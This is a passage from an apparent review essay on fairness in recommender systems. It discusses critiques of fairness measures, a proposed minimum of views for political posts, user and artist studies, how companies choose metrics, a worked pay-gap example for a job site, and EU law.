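Other critics think the whole debate is too narrow. Kong argues that distribution can explain why losing a job or income is wrong, but not why stereotypes or erasure are wrong, which rank some groups below others. On this view, people should also be able to relate to each other as equals. If a music service gave newcomers half of all exposure but listed all their songs under the heading "amateurs", exposure measures would not detect the insult.

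Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the debate about making algorithms fair is misguided because an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. That criticism is strongest for measures that cover only the model, such as how well gender can be guessed from its internal representation of a user. It is weaker for measures of exposure, because exposure is itself partly an outcome for an artist who needs an audience.

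### Is it good for people to get what they prefer?

Recall and NDCG count a recommendation as beneficial if it matches the user's recorded preferences, and merit measures usually take an item's merit from the same records. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that this basis is unsound. Researchers commonly say that recommenders estimate users' preferences in order to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck interpret this as a moral justification, namely that recommenders are good because they satisfy people's preferences and thereby make them better off.

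They object that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. They argue that it relies on old economic ideas that decades of work in the behavioural sciences and philosophy have contradicted. They therefore doubt that recommender data reflect the preferences that matter for welfare, and they outline a research programme to address these problems.

Equal recall may not mean equal benefit. Suppose listener 1 plays songs they enjoy, while listener 3 can't stop playing a song that makes them miserable. A service that predicts both habits perfectly has a recall of 1 for each listener, so the gap in recall between them is 0.

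The best objection is that a recommender can be justified without any theory of welfare. People may have a right to choose what they listen to, even if the choice does them no good, and a service that follows their choices respects that right. They also express some preferences deliberately, through controls such as the upvotes, swipes and reports of rule-breaking content that *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) mentions. Equal recall would then mean that the service follows everyone's choices equally well.

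This objection works for a listener who searches for a song or blocks an artist. It is much less convincing when the system infers a preference from how long someone watched a video, and many recommenders depend on such signals. Deliberate signals have problems too, because people may misstate their preferences to get better recommendations. The same 2022 paper concludes that designers who use methods for combining people's preferences still have to make moral choices. The objection therefore defends measures based on deliberate choices, but those based on clicks and viewing time still need the account that Khosrowi and Beck find missing.

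### A guaranteed minimum for political speech

One argument about political posts starts from what their writers are owed, whatever readers prefer. Brown (2026), in *Democracy Needs Reach*, builds on the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view that citizens should have equal opportunity to influence political decisions. Equal votes don't secure that opportunity if some people have far more money or time to sway other voters. Brown adds reach, the capacity to be heard, to the resources a democracy should distribute fairly.

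Social media distribute attention very unevenly. Brown cites a study of Twitter by Zhu and Lerman, in which the top 20 per cent of users had more than 96 per cent of followers and 93 per cent of retweets. Some of this inequality could be fair, since audiences may find some people more worth hearing. Ideally, two people with equal ambition and ability to interest an audience would have the same chance of getting its attention.

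A platform can't tell how much of someone's low reach is due to a lack of money, time or skill with the technology. Brown therefore proposes a principle of charity, under which platforms should not assume that people with little reach deserve to have little. This may promote some speakers who would have had few readers even without these disadvantages, but Brown considers it worse to fail to promote speakers whom the disadvantages held back.

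The practical proposal is a *recommendation floor*. Suppose the median user's political posts get fewer than 500 views in total per week. The platform could verify which accounts belong to different people and guarantee each of those accounts 500 views per post for up to ten political posts a week, or up to 5,000 views in all. It would choose viewers by interest and place, so a post about bike lanes in Tokyo would go to people there who follow local politics. Posts that break the platform's rules would get no guarantee.

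In terms of the four choices, the proposal compares account holders and counts views as the benefit. All of them have an equal claim to views because they are citizens, however relevant their posts are, and the pattern is a minimum number of views for each. Brown's ideal is equality, so the minimum is only a step towards it. Brown also discusses a maximum but doesn't defend one, partly because it could stop a video of police brutality from spreading.

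Brown answers the objection that platforms are private property by comparing them to cafés. Café owners may choose whom to invite into their living rooms, but they may not turn customers away because of their race. Brown responds to the objection that floors would cost influencers and platforms money by arguing that democratic aims can justify limits on business, just as health aims justify warnings on cigarettes.

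The hardest objection to answer is that guaranteeing a speaker an audience imposes on listeners who would have chosen something else. This objection fits an approach by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, described in *Pluralism and Listeners’ Choices Online*, that puts listeners' interests at the centre of free speech law. Brown replies that users could still scroll past posts and block accounts, and that they have little control over what algorithms recommend to them now.

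The numbers strengthen the objection. Each guaranteed view requires a user to see a post, so if all users had verified accounts and used the full guarantee, the average user would have to see 5,000 guaranteed posts a week, or about 700 a day. If only one user in a hundred did so, the average would be 50 a week, which is easy to accommodate. The proposal's figures are only illustrative, and Brown calls for platform data and simulations to find suitable ones. But a floor that is workable only while few people use it is a poor guarantee of equal opportunity, so it would probably have to be much lower.

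The reply about scrolling also creates a problem for Brown's own argument. If most viewers scroll past the guaranteed posts, the floor burdens them little but also gives the posts' authors little influence. Brown can answer that citizens are owed a chance to be heard, but not agreement. But a post that is on screen for half a second counts as a view, and it is doubtful that its author has been heard.

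## Which inequalities are unfair, and who decides?

To show that a service is unfair, people need a principle of justice and an argument that it applies to that service. Deldjoo and colleagues complain that most papers on fair recommendation skip that argument and don't make clear which normative claim they address or who is making it. Deldjoo and colleagues don't give a figure for how many papers do this.

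In the running example, a full claim might be that the music service owes newcomers half of all exposure, because established artists got their audiences from earlier recommendations. People could dispute the amount, the reason, or whether the service owes artists anything. A typical paper takes that target as given and shows that a new method gets closer to it than an old one. Deldjoo and colleagues regard this as almost trivial, since simple re-ranking moves lists towards any chosen target. The hard part is knowing the right target for a given service. They also saw little sign of debate outside computer science about questions such as whether it is fair to recommend niche films. Job recommendation is an exception, because discrimination in hiring is a public issue.

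The choice of claim matters because it can change the remedy. If an online shop recommends the products that earn it the most, Deldjoo and colleagues suggest that the wrong may be letting customers believe the recommendations are tailored to their needs, rather than pursuing profit. If so, the shop could fix the problem by labelling the recommendations honestly, which would not change any score calculated from the recommendation lists.

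In *Not Just Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to define the harm before they measure it. One of their examples is a search for the best athletes of the century that returns too few women. Female athletes lose attention, and the people searching get a false picture of sport. Counting the women in the results would reflect both harms, although they affect different people.

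Researchers who build general tools can reasonably leave the target to whoever uses them, but their papers usually give the user little or no guidance on how to set it. A researcher who calls a particular recommender unfair because of its score is already relying on a target, and so can't leave that choice to the user.

### Users who supply more data

Some researchers divide users by how active they are, find that the active ones get more accurate recommendations, and call the difference unfair. Deldjoo and colleagues find this reasoning hard to follow. A recommender has more data on someone who has played 500 songs than on someone who has played five, so its recommendations will usually be better for the first person even if it makes the best possible use of the data on both. Some people also have short records because they refuse to let the service collect data. Making active users' recommendations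 worse to close the gap could be unfair to them.

Light use is not always a choice. Deldjoo and colleagues accept that some groups may have had fewer opportunities to use a system. Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues mention children, second-language learners, disabled people and people with slow internet connections, all of whom may struggle with a design made for a default user. If blind listeners use an app less because it works badly with their screen readers, they supply less data and get worse lists. The service can hardly excuse those lists by citing light use, which its own design caused. Even people who refuse tracking may have a complaint, because a large drop in quality pressures them to give up their privacy.

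With two songs per list, recall is 1 for listener 1 and 0 for listener 3. Suppose listener 1 has used the app for years. The gap would be the same whether listener 3 joined yesterday, refuses tracking, or nearly gave up on the app because it showed only established artists. The last reason would give listener 3 by far the strongest complaint. An evaluator can narrow down the cause by comparing people with equally long histories. If women with about 100 plays get worse lists than men with as many, the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

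The worry about heavy users applies only to some remedies. A service could ask new users a few questions about their taste without making recommendations worse for heavy users. Deldjoo and colleagues describe a re-ranking method by Naghiaei and colleagues that improved fairness to both users and items without reducing recommendation quality, and sometimes raised it.

### Items that few people want

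Many researchers try to increase the exposure of the *long tail*, the many items that few people use. Deldjoo and colleagues object that some items are unpopular because they are poor. Measures that count long-tail recommendations usually don't account for the items' quality, and researchers seldom say how much exposure these items should get. Suppose the music service counts songs c, d, e and f as its long tail. Putting either c or d in listener 3's top two would raise the long tail's exposure by the same amount, although listener 3 likes d and nobody likes c.

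Supporters can answer that popularity partly reflects earlier exposure, so low popularity doesn't prove that an item is poor. An item can also be unpopular in general and still suit a particular person, as song d suits listener 3. *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations* (Alves, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) describes two situations in which a bias towards popular items becomes a question of fairness: new providers can hardly enter the market, or the system consistently favours the content of the current majority. These situations are better starting points than popularity itself, because evidence can help show whether they occur. For instance, a music service could check how many of the artists who joined last year have reached any listeners.

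Items in the long tail are also too varied for one claim of unfairness to cover them all. In the MovieLens data that Alves and colleagues prepared, the 108 most popular films received about a fifth of all ratings, while the tail contained 6,418 of the roughly 8,000 films. It could include neglected small productions, expensive failures and films that were not very good. Newcomers or small studios would be a more plausible group to consider unfairly treated, since their members share something that could have held them back.

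### Members who pay

Deldjoo and colleagues mention that payment might justify serving some users better than others. Subscribers and free users each get the service they signed up for, and subscriptions may fund the free version.

How far this applies depends on what the money buys. If listener 1 pays for a more accurate recommender, listener 3's list doesn't change. If the artist behind song a pays for first place, the other artists lose any chance of that place, and some listeners get a song that suits them less. Those listeners may also believe that the list reflects only their taste, as the shop's customers did.

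Favouring users who pay can also be a problem when the recommended items are scarce. Suppose a job site shows the best vacancies to subscribers first. People who are out of work need those vacancies most and are least able to pay, and every job a subscriber gets is no longer open to anyone else. Deldjoo and colleagues call it indirect unfairness when a system disadvantages people through something linked to a protected characteristic, for example by using their address as a stand-in for race. A subscribers-first rule could have a similar effect if one ethnic group has less money. An identical gap in recall between subscribers and others would be much harder to justify on the job site than on the music app.

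### Lists that follow past taste

Critics see calibrating recommendations to a user's past taste as ordinary personalisation under a new name. Sacilotti, Souza and Manzato disagree in *Counteracting Popularity-Bias and Improving Diversity Through Calibrated Recommendations*, saying that unfairness can harm users when a system doesn't recommend items according to their preferences. Even Deldjoo and colleagues accept that calibration can be seen as a form of group fairness without a protected attribute. For example, people who love independent films form an implicit group that the majority's taste might otherwise crowd out. When this group gets suitable lists, independent films also gain exposure.

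Calibration can work as intended for users and still do little for small producers, as an experiment by Alves and colleagues shows. They calibrated lists of films by production budget to include some low-budget films. Because calibration follows each person's own ratings, it also added high-budget ones. Of the 32 participants who chose a film that this calibration had added, only six chose a low-budget film. If a service's operators think they owe small producers more exposure, they should measure that exposure directly.

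### Groups that come from the data

Almost any dataset records who used what, which is enough to group users by activity and items by popularity. Deldjoo and colleagues also found papers that group accommodation by price range or products by price and year. One paper groups people by how accurate their recommendations are, so the grouping itself creates a gap in accuracy.

Laws protect people from discrimination by gender or ethnicity because people have suffered it. Groups such as "owners of mid-priced flats" have no comparable history. Deldjoo and colleagues explain that experiments with such groups are usually meant to show that an algorithm works for any groups one might supply. This is a reasonable way to test the algorithm, but it gives no reason to think that anyone was treated unfairly in the first place.

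Even when researchers choose a group with a recognised claim, the dataset may limit how they define it. Howorka examined 24 papers and found that they usually treat gender as binary or leave it undefined. People outside the two categories are then missing from the fairness score.

MovieLens is a weak test of discrimination, even in the versions that record users' gender. Researchers can use it to test whether a method narrows a gap between men's and women's film recommendations, but not whether the method would help women find better jobs, because film ratings include no information about employers, qualifications or hiring decisions.

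Results from MovieLens may not even carry over to other film viewers. Alves and colleagues used MovieLens data to tune a calibration method to replace about two films in every list of ten. In a test with 365 people, it replaced only 0.8 on average. MovieLens users mostly favour blockbusters, while the participants had rated a wider range of films, partly because the researchers' website deliberately showed them less popular ones. For the main experiment, the team switched to a different calibration method and chose its settings using these participants' data.

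### Measuring before anyone has shown a wrong

Some wrongs come to light only because somebody measured a disparity first, so the complaint about missing claims is not a reason to measure nothing until researchers have settled what is fair. Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues cite research by Ali and colleagues on online advertising. Even when advertisers try to reach men and women equally, for instance with an advert for a well-paid job, the way the platform allocates adverts can lead to a gap. If nobody intended the gap, asking about intentions wouldn't reveal it. Deldjoo and colleagues mention another example, Buolamwini and Gebru's study of commercial face classification. The systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and separate figures for gender and for skin colour did not show the full extent of this.

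These examples support treating a measured disparity as a warning sign. A reasonable suspicion that a gap might harm someone is enough to justify looking for its cause. Changing the lists to close the gap requires an argument that it does harm someone, because somebody else usually loses places in the lists or gets worse recommendations. It is therefore useful simply to report that active users get better lists, but a researcher who builds a recommender to remove that difference should explain whom it harms.

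Choosing what to monitor also involves values. We check whether exposure differs by artists' gender because we already have reason to expect unfair treatment there. Nobody checks whether artists whose names begin with M get their share of exposure, although the data would allow it. So the reply weakens the demand for a normative claim but doesn't remove it.

### What users and providers say

Researchers have rarely asked users about supposedly fairer lists. One of the earlier exceptions is Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (a different team from the one behind the survey of definitions). They built a system that recommends university subjects, as a first step towards a career, from people's likes on Facebook. A *gender-aware* version learned only from people of the user's own gender. The *debiased* version represented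 each user as a list of numbers p and removed the part of it that pointed along the difference between the average woman and the average man:

$$p' = p - (p \cdot v)\,v$$

Here v is that difference, scaled to length 1. On stored data, the debiased version was more accurate and did about 2 per cent better on a measure of the gap between women's and men's predicted scores.

The team then gave each of 202 students at a US university three suggestions from one of the two versions. A suggestion scored 1 if the student would consider it, 0.5 if they didn't know and 0 if they wouldn't. The gender-aware version averaged 0.372 and the debiased one 0.279, a statistically significant difference. Students were least willing to consider subjects they thought the other gender dominated (0.23, against 0.36 for subjects dominated by their own). Yet only about one in twenty disagreed that gender stereotypes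 in career choice are undesirable.

Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that unconscious bias may have made students prefer the biased system. Their study is weak evidence for this explanation, because no student compared the two versions and 82 per cent had already settled on a subject. The debiased version also left out a term that favours common subjects, so students may have turned down some suggestions because they were obscure. The result does show that a better fairness score doesn't guarantee acceptance.

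Alves and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 500 people, over 95 per cent of them women and most of them from a Brazilian book-review site. Participants rated some films, received ten recommendations and picked one. Some groups also saw a message that the list might include lesser-known films, films with smaller budgets, or both. The 430 people who completed the questionnaire and passed an attention check rated the fairness of the recommendations from 1 to 7:

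| List | No message | With message |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.54 | 6.12 |
| Calibrated by popularity | 5.97 | 5.76 |
| Calibrated by budget | 5.53 | 5.98 |

The standard list with a message got the highest rating, although the message did not change how the system chose the films. According to the abstract, calibration made no measurable difference without an explanation. However, the popularity-calibrated list did slightly better than the standard one even without a message (p = 0.03). When the researchers asked directly whether it is fair to recommend less popular or cheaper films now and then, the average answer was about 6.5 out of 7. People seem to approve of the idea but have trouble recognising it in a list of ten films.

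Users may find it easier to notice when a list doesn't fit their own taste. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment by Lesota and colleagues in which 56 participants compared five lists of music. The participants noticed differences in popularity between algorithms when asked how well the lists matched what they usually listen to.

Newer studies suggest that listeners connect fairness with control. Khan, Nieuwkoop and Masthoff, in *User-Driven Fairness in Music Recommendations* (2025), let 42 people aged 19 to 25 in the Netherlands set sliders for popularity, artist gender, nationality and variety of genre. Perceived fairness averaged about 5 out of 7 and was closely correlated with perceived control (r = 0.84). The study had no group without sliders, so it can't show that control caused the ratings. People who liked the app may have rated it highly on everything.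 Participants' priorities also differed. All but one considered genre important, although variety of genre is arguably not a question of fairness. Only a slight majority considered artist gender important, and fewer than half considered nationality important.

Information about artists seems to have less influence on choices. In *Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation* (Khan, Herder and colleagues, 2026), 28 people ranked 20 songs by taste, then saw which songs the researchers associated with women artists, older generations, LGBTQ+ culture or nearby European countries. When allowed to revise their rankings, 24 changed nothing. The researchers suggest that people like to stick to earlier decisions. A simpler explanation is that people were asked to rank songs by taste, and a label doesn't change how a song sounds. Labels were somewhat more successful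 in *Effects of Representation Nudges on the Perception of Playlist Recommendations* (Khan, Herder and Kaya, 2025). Users appreciated them if they already saw the group as a minority that needs attention, and some changed their playlists, particularly where the change suited their own taste.

In interviews, 14 Dutch artists broadly agreed that they should have more control over who gets their music recommended, and that platforms should actively make recommendations more diverse. They disagreed on whether platforms should intervene to balance gender or promote local music. *Looking at the FAccTs* (Dinnissen, Saccardi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed music industry professionals, who also wanted streaming services to take charge of increasing diversity, including variety in what people listen to. *Perceptions of Fairness in Music Streaming* (Holm and Sørensen, 2026) found that listeners were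 often critical of streaming and that their views of fairness were subjective and partly economic. Exposure measures do not capture what artists earn per play.

### Should these preferences settle the matter?

Deldjoo and colleagues distinguish descriptive ethics, which studies what people believe is right, from normative ethics, which asks what is right. Surveys and experiments are descriptive, but they are still relevant to normative questions because people often know things about their own situation that a researcher doesn't. Wang, Wang and colleagues mention that even an unbiased student might avoid a field dominated by the other gender because they expect discrimination at work. The student would face the consequences of ignoring that risk, so they have good reason to want the final say.

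Having the final say over one's own career is different from deciding what the system should offer others. In the study, the gender-aware version suggested computer science and mechanical engineering only to men. The score of 0.23 for subjects associated with the other gender is low but not zero. A woman who would have considered computer science never got the chance to say so, and other women's preferences are a poor reason to withhold the suggestion from her.

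Wang, Wang and colleagues propose explanations and persuasion to "nudge" people towards accepting debiased recommendations. Explaining why a subject appears in the list leaves the decision with the student. Persuasion is harder to defend, because the designers would be deciding which of a student's preferences count as bias. To justify that decision, they would need the kind of argued normative claim that Deldjoo and colleagues find missing.

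Perceived fairness would also make a bad target for a service. In the film experiment, the service could have got its best fairness rating by adding a one-sentence explanation and leaving the standard list unchanged. Explanations can still be worth giving. *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), an interview study, proposes three features to help users understand and trust systems with fairness goals. But that trust is only worth having if the lists match the explanation, and checking this requires measuring the lists themselves.

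The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. Alves and colleagues cite a study in which people who expected a bad outcome for themselves tended to judge an algorithm's process less fair. Artists benefit from more exposure and listeners benefit from hearing what they like, so neither group is a neutral judge of what the other is owed. If the music service put the matter to a vote of its listeners, listeners 1 and 2 could outvote listener 3 and keep song d out of sight without losing any song they like.

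## How can a measure be chosen in practice?

Companies have to choose fairness measures even though users, providers and researchers disagree about what is fair. Most of what we know about how they choose comes from interviews with the people who do this work. The interviews cover few people, mostly at large firms, so they show which difficulties arise but not how common each is.

### How engineers choose now

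*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports 2022 interviews with 11 machine learning practitioners at seven big technology companies. Work on fairness starts when the legal team tells the engineers which data, such as sensitive attributes, they may not use. The engineers then guess where the system might be unfair and write measures to test their guesses. They usually begin with their own measures from earlier projects, and one interviewee called these first attempts "intuition-based". Once real users see the recommendations, unexpected problems appear and the engineers write more measures. A typical project produces over five new measures.

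The participants found published measures hard to adapt. One had no time to read papers, and another said that engineers have to work out a formula for their own service anyway. Many measures assume only a few groups, while a large platform may have thousands. Half of the participants also had trouble reusing their own companies' measures, because they could find the old code but no explanation of it.

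Home-made measures may fit a service better than published ones, but they get far less scrutiny. Even among published exposure measures, Rampisela and colleagues found faults in all eight that they examined first.

All the participants' companies also had fairness teams, which gave feedback once testing on live users began. Most participants could decide whether to follow this feedback. One said that their team would normally remove a single feature on request, but that anything requiring a lot of work would need a broader discussion.

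Smith (2025), in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, combines five interview and focus-group studies with 102 participants in total, including users, content creators, people on dating apps, staff at two companies and fairness experts. In one of these studies, *Scoping Fairness Objectives and Identifying Fairness Metrics for Recommender Systems* (2023), Smith, Beattie and Cramer asked 15 practitioners at Spotify to choose a measure using a decision tree. An earlier paper from the project, *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022), argued that measures can't help detect unfair treatment if they exist only in academic papers.

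Someone using the tree first decides whether the concern is for users or providers, and for groups or individuals. For groups of providers, they also decide whether to look at one group or compare several, and whether the problem is a low position in the rankings or a small share of the recommendations overall. A last question about the fairness objective leads to a short list of published measures.

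Four participants said the choice between ranking position and overall share was the hardest, and three of them felt they lacked the technical knowledge for it. Four found the choice between groups and individuals one of the easiest, but all four picked the option that fitted their problem less well. One of them wanted to know how stereotypes affected providers from different countries, which calls for comparing groups, but chose individual fairness. Another participant followed the branches that sounded familiar, partly because product managers already use the word "utility" and would support it.

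Smith concludes that a problem often has several equally appropriate measures. For example, one participant who worried about little-known artists could reasonably have compared their exposure either with a target share or with the exposure of another group of little-known artists. But the participant who chose individual fairness for a problem about countries made a mistake, which better explanations in the tree could have prevented.

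Other choices are hard even for people who understand all the terms. Smith also interviewed staff at Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. No formula can decide which loans Kiva should rank first. Ranking high-risk loans first helps borrowers in unstable markets, but lenders lose more money and have less to lend again. Ranking low-risk loans first protects lenders but further excludes those borrowers.

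The Spotify participants thought that product managers should make such high-level choices and leave the details to engineers. But some had seen the decision fall to whichever engineer wrote the code.

### Pragmatic fairness

In a final study with 21 experts on fairness, Smith examined how people evaluate fairness when they can't do it properly. Smith calls this *pragmatic fairness* and defines it as "the path from constraints to satisficing in industry settings". *Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means settling for a good enough option because time and information are limited. The constraints are competing interests within the company, a lack of power or data, and the need to win support from managers.

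In the experts' examples, teams without data on users' gender or ethnicity measured inequality across the whole platform, for instance with the Gini index. Teams that could not talk to users created test accounts, such as one for a nurse in Bangladesh, and looked at what the system recommended. Several experts preferred simple measures because executives have to understand a measure before they will pay for work on it. Some set no minimum level of fairness and instead chose the fairest model that kept the loss in a business measure, such as engagement with a social media feed, below a fixed limit.

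Smith defends these compromises as better than doing nothing, but admits that some can make harm worse. Teams that wait for complaints on social media, for example, act only after someone has been harmed. The substitute measures may also miss the problem, because the Gini index ignores which group the unseen items belong to.

The limit on business losses deserves more suspicion than the other compromises. A team that accepts a 0.5 per cent loss of engagement but not a 1 per cent loss has decided how much fairness is worth, even if everyone calls the limit a technical constraint. Smith suggests that a company could ideally do the reverse, and set a limit on how far fairness may fall while it improves its business results. The company would still have to choose that limit, but would have to defend it as a decision about fairness.

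### What the published guidance offers

In May 2024, 41 people met at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to discuss how to evaluate recommender systems. *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, the report of the meeting, edited by Bauer, Said and Zangerle, includes advice from a working group on fairness. The group offers "best meta-practices" for planning, carrying out and reporting an evaluation. It doesn't recommend particular measures, because it thinks the right one depends on the application.

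The group wants evaluators to start with a specific harm and evidence that it matters. It cites as a model music recommendation research that began with interviews in which artists described the harm from gender imbalance. Evaluators should then choose data and a measure, and go back to the people affected to ask whether the design captures their concern.

Bauer and colleagues warn that several measures work only if everyone belongs to one of two known groups, which is rarely true of real data. They also advise against guessing people's gender from names or photographs. Evaluators should test the final recommendations even if they have changed only one component, since a fairer component doesn't guarantee fairer recommendations.

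Bauer and colleagues also ask whether one person's gain is another's loss. This is true of exposure, but one user can get a more suitable list without anyone else's getting worse. A measure of the gap between users can therefore reward making the better-served users' lists worse without helping anyone else. As an alternative, they mention adding up the logarithms of each group's total benefit. This sum rises most when the worst-served group gains and falls when any group loses. In some cases, they think it is enough to report each group's results separately, without a fairness score.

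*De-centering the (Traditional) user* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) presents guidance from another Dagstuhl working group. The guidance has four stages: identifying everyone the system affects, asking what they value, turning their values into measures, and combining the measures if necessary. The first stage includes groups that most fairness research leaves out, such as songwriters who earn royalties, concert venues and regulators. The people consulted also check whether the finished measures reflect their goals.

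For example, an artist may want a recommender to help build an audience. Burke and colleagues suggest this measure:

$$m = \frac{n}{|A|}$$

Here |A| is the number of the artist's regular listeners, and n is the number of other people who were recommended one of the artist's songs and played it to the end. An artist with 50 regular listeners and ten new listeners scores 0.2, while a star with a million regular listeners and 10,000 new ones scores 0.01. The measure is close to what artists want, but it has a fault of the kind Rampisela looks for. It divides by zero for new artists with no regular listeners, who need the recommender most.

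Burke and colleagues list several ways to combine different people's measures when they conflict. An evaluator can give each measure a weight, turn some into minimum requirements, calculate a system's distance from the Pareto frontier, or train a model on experts' judgements of which system is better overall. Someone still has to set the weights and minimum requirements or choose the experts.

Rampisela observes that the field has no clear standard for judging how good a fairness measure is. Rampisela and colleagues advise evaluators to use the corrected versions of measures, leave out measures that nearly duplicate each other, and report scores for both groups and individuals. This advice is narrower than the Dagstuhl guidance but easier to follow.

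All of this guidance rejects the idea of one best measure. It differs in which decisions it helps with:

| Guidance | What it helps to decide | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's decision tree | Which published measures fit a stated goal | The goal, and the choice among measures that fit it |
| Bauer and colleagues | Whether the data and the formula match a stated harm | Which harm to study and what the target should be |
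| Burke and colleagues | Whom to consult and how to turn their values into measures | Whose values prevail in a conflict |
| Rampisela | Which formulas work and which are redundant | Whether equality, merit or something else is fair |

The sources also disagree on two points that affect the choice. Bauer and colleagues say that the Gini index allows comparisons between datasets, but its maximum depends on the size of the catalogue. With two places per list, a score of 0.6 is close to the worst possible score for six songs but only two thirds of the worst possible score for twenty. At least for small catalogues, evaluators should compare scores corrected for catalogue size.

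The other disagreement is about whether making recommendations fairer makes them less accurate. Burke and colleagues list accuracy and fairness among the goals that earlier research has found to conflict. Bauer and colleagues think there isn't enough evidence for such a trade-off. A company can avoid the dispute by measuring both on its own data instead of assuming a trade-off.

### A job site with a pay gap

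Smith mentions a job site that recommends lower-paid jobs to women than to men. Suppose the site's managers suspect this problem and want to measure it. They have seven choices to make:

| Step | The site's choice | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Women see worse-paid jobs than equally qualified men | Normative, though data must show that it happens |
| People affected | Job seekers, and employers who miss good applicants | Factual at first, then normative: whose losses count? |
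| Benefit | Advertised yearly pay of jobs that suit the person | Normative, within the limits of the data |
| Target distribution | Equal average pay for women and men with the same qualifications | Normative |
| Groups | Women and men, by the gender they state | Normative, with technical problems of missing data |
| Cut-off | The first five jobs, which fill the screen | Technical, if only visible jobs count |
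| Measure | The average pay gap at equal qualifications | Mostly technical |

The site counts a job as a benefit only if the person meets its requirements and it fits the place and hours they asked for. If pay alone counted, the site could close the gap by showing women management jobs that they have no chance of getting. But matching jobs to the requested hours means that people who ask for part-time work will see lower yearly pay. The site could compare hourly pay instead, which treats the wish for shorter hours as a personal choice. Someone who thinks that women often work part-time because they have no childcare might object to this.

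Suppose the site has senior and junior job seekers, and finds the following for the first five jobs:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share with senior qualifications | 60% | 40% |
| Average pay shown to senior people | €60,000 | €57,000 |
| Average pay shown to junior people | €40,000 | €38,000 |
| Average pay shown to everyone | €52,000 | €45,600 |

The total gap is €6,400. To find the gap at equal qualifications, let M_q and W_q be the average pay shown to men and women at qualification level q, and let w_q be the share of women at that level. Then

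$$\text{gap} = \frac{\sum_q w_q\,(M_q - W_q)}{\sum_q w_q\,M_q} = \frac{0.4 \times 3{,}000 + 0.6 \times 2{,}000}{0.4 \times 60{,}000 + 0.6 \times 40{,}000} = \frac{2{,}400}{48{,}000} = 5\%$$

So €2,400 of the difference is between equally qualified people, and the other €4,000 arises because fewer women have senior qualifications. The arithmetic doesn't show how much of the difference the site should remove. The target in the table makes the site responsible only for the €2,400. Someone who thinks that women had fewer chances to become senior, and that the site should make up for this, would want it to remove some of the €4,000 too.

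Burke and colleagues face the same choice in their own example, which is about recommending candidates to recruiters. Their measure is the difference between two probabilities:

$$P(\text{contacted} \mid \text{qualified, not male}) - P(\text{contacted} \mid \text{qualified, male})$$

They call this statistical parity, but it covers only qualified people, so it is closer to equal opportunity and can be zero even if the site's definition of "qualified" excludes most women. Their text also switches between the chance that the system suggests a candidate and the chance that a recruiter contacts them. The site should measure both, since a gap in contacts without a gap in suggestions suggests that the recruiters are the source.

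The managers should then look for ways to cheat their measure, as Bauer and colleagues advise. The easiest way is to show men worse jobs. If the site lowered the pay of the jobs it shows men to €57,000 at the senior level and €38,000 at the junior level, the gap would be zero, but no woman would be better off. The sum of logarithms would detect this, because it would fall by about 0.05 after this change but rise by about 0.05 if the site instead raised women's pay to the men's level. The sum also rises when only men gain, so it can't replace the gap. The site could report both or, more simply, publish the average pay for each group next to the gap.

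A 5 per cent gap could mean that every woman sees jobs paying 5 per cent less, or that a quarter of women see jobs paying 20 per cent less and the rest see no difference. To follow the advice to report individual scores too, the site could add the share of women shown jobs paying at least 10 per cent less than the average for men with the same qualifications. This share would be zero in the first case and, if the pay shown to women otherwise varied little, about a quarter in the second.

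The site can also repeat the calculation for the top ten jobs to see whether better-paid jobs rank just below the women's top five. It should report people who gave another gender or none as separate groups. If it also divides people by age, ethnicity and region, some groups will be so small that their averages mean little. It doesn't need to add the ratio of women's pay to men's at equal qualifications, because that ratio, 95 per cent, expresses the same result in another form.

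Nothing in the formula tells the managers whether a 5 per cent gap is acceptable, so they might hope that the law does.

### What the law requires

The engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed found fairness easier to define where a law applied, but even then they had no standard method for meeting the legal goal. Legal rules also differ between similar systems. In the United States, for example, racial discrimination is illegal in job recommendations but not in recommendations on dating apps.

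The EU's Digital Services Act mainly requires openness about how recommender systems work. Online platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling, and assess each year whether their systems endanger fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. The Act doesn't specify a fairness measure for that assessment.

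The EU AI Act sorts systems by risk. Burke and colleagues expect most music recommenders to pose an acceptable risk, but say that systems for the job market may create substantial risks for some people. The Act classes AI for recruitment, including the targeting of job adverts, as high-risk, so the job site probably falls into this class. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. They must also test their systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but the Act lets them choose which ones. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

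EU employment law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination between women and men. Indirect discrimination is a practice that looks neutral but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A recommender that never uses gender could still have this effect. The definition helps the site choose its groups and shows that the site should look for justifications, but it contains no formula. How far EU law binds a site that isn't itself the employer may depend on national law.

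Under the EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency, employers must review their pay together with workers' representatives if average pay for women and men in the same category of workers differs by at least 5 per cent and the employer neither justifies the difference nor corrects it within six months. The 5 per cent threshold applies to what an employer pays its staff, so the job site can't treat it as a legal limit for recommendations. The directive also entitles applicants to learn the starting pay or pay range before an interview, which should make it easier for job sites to get the data they need.

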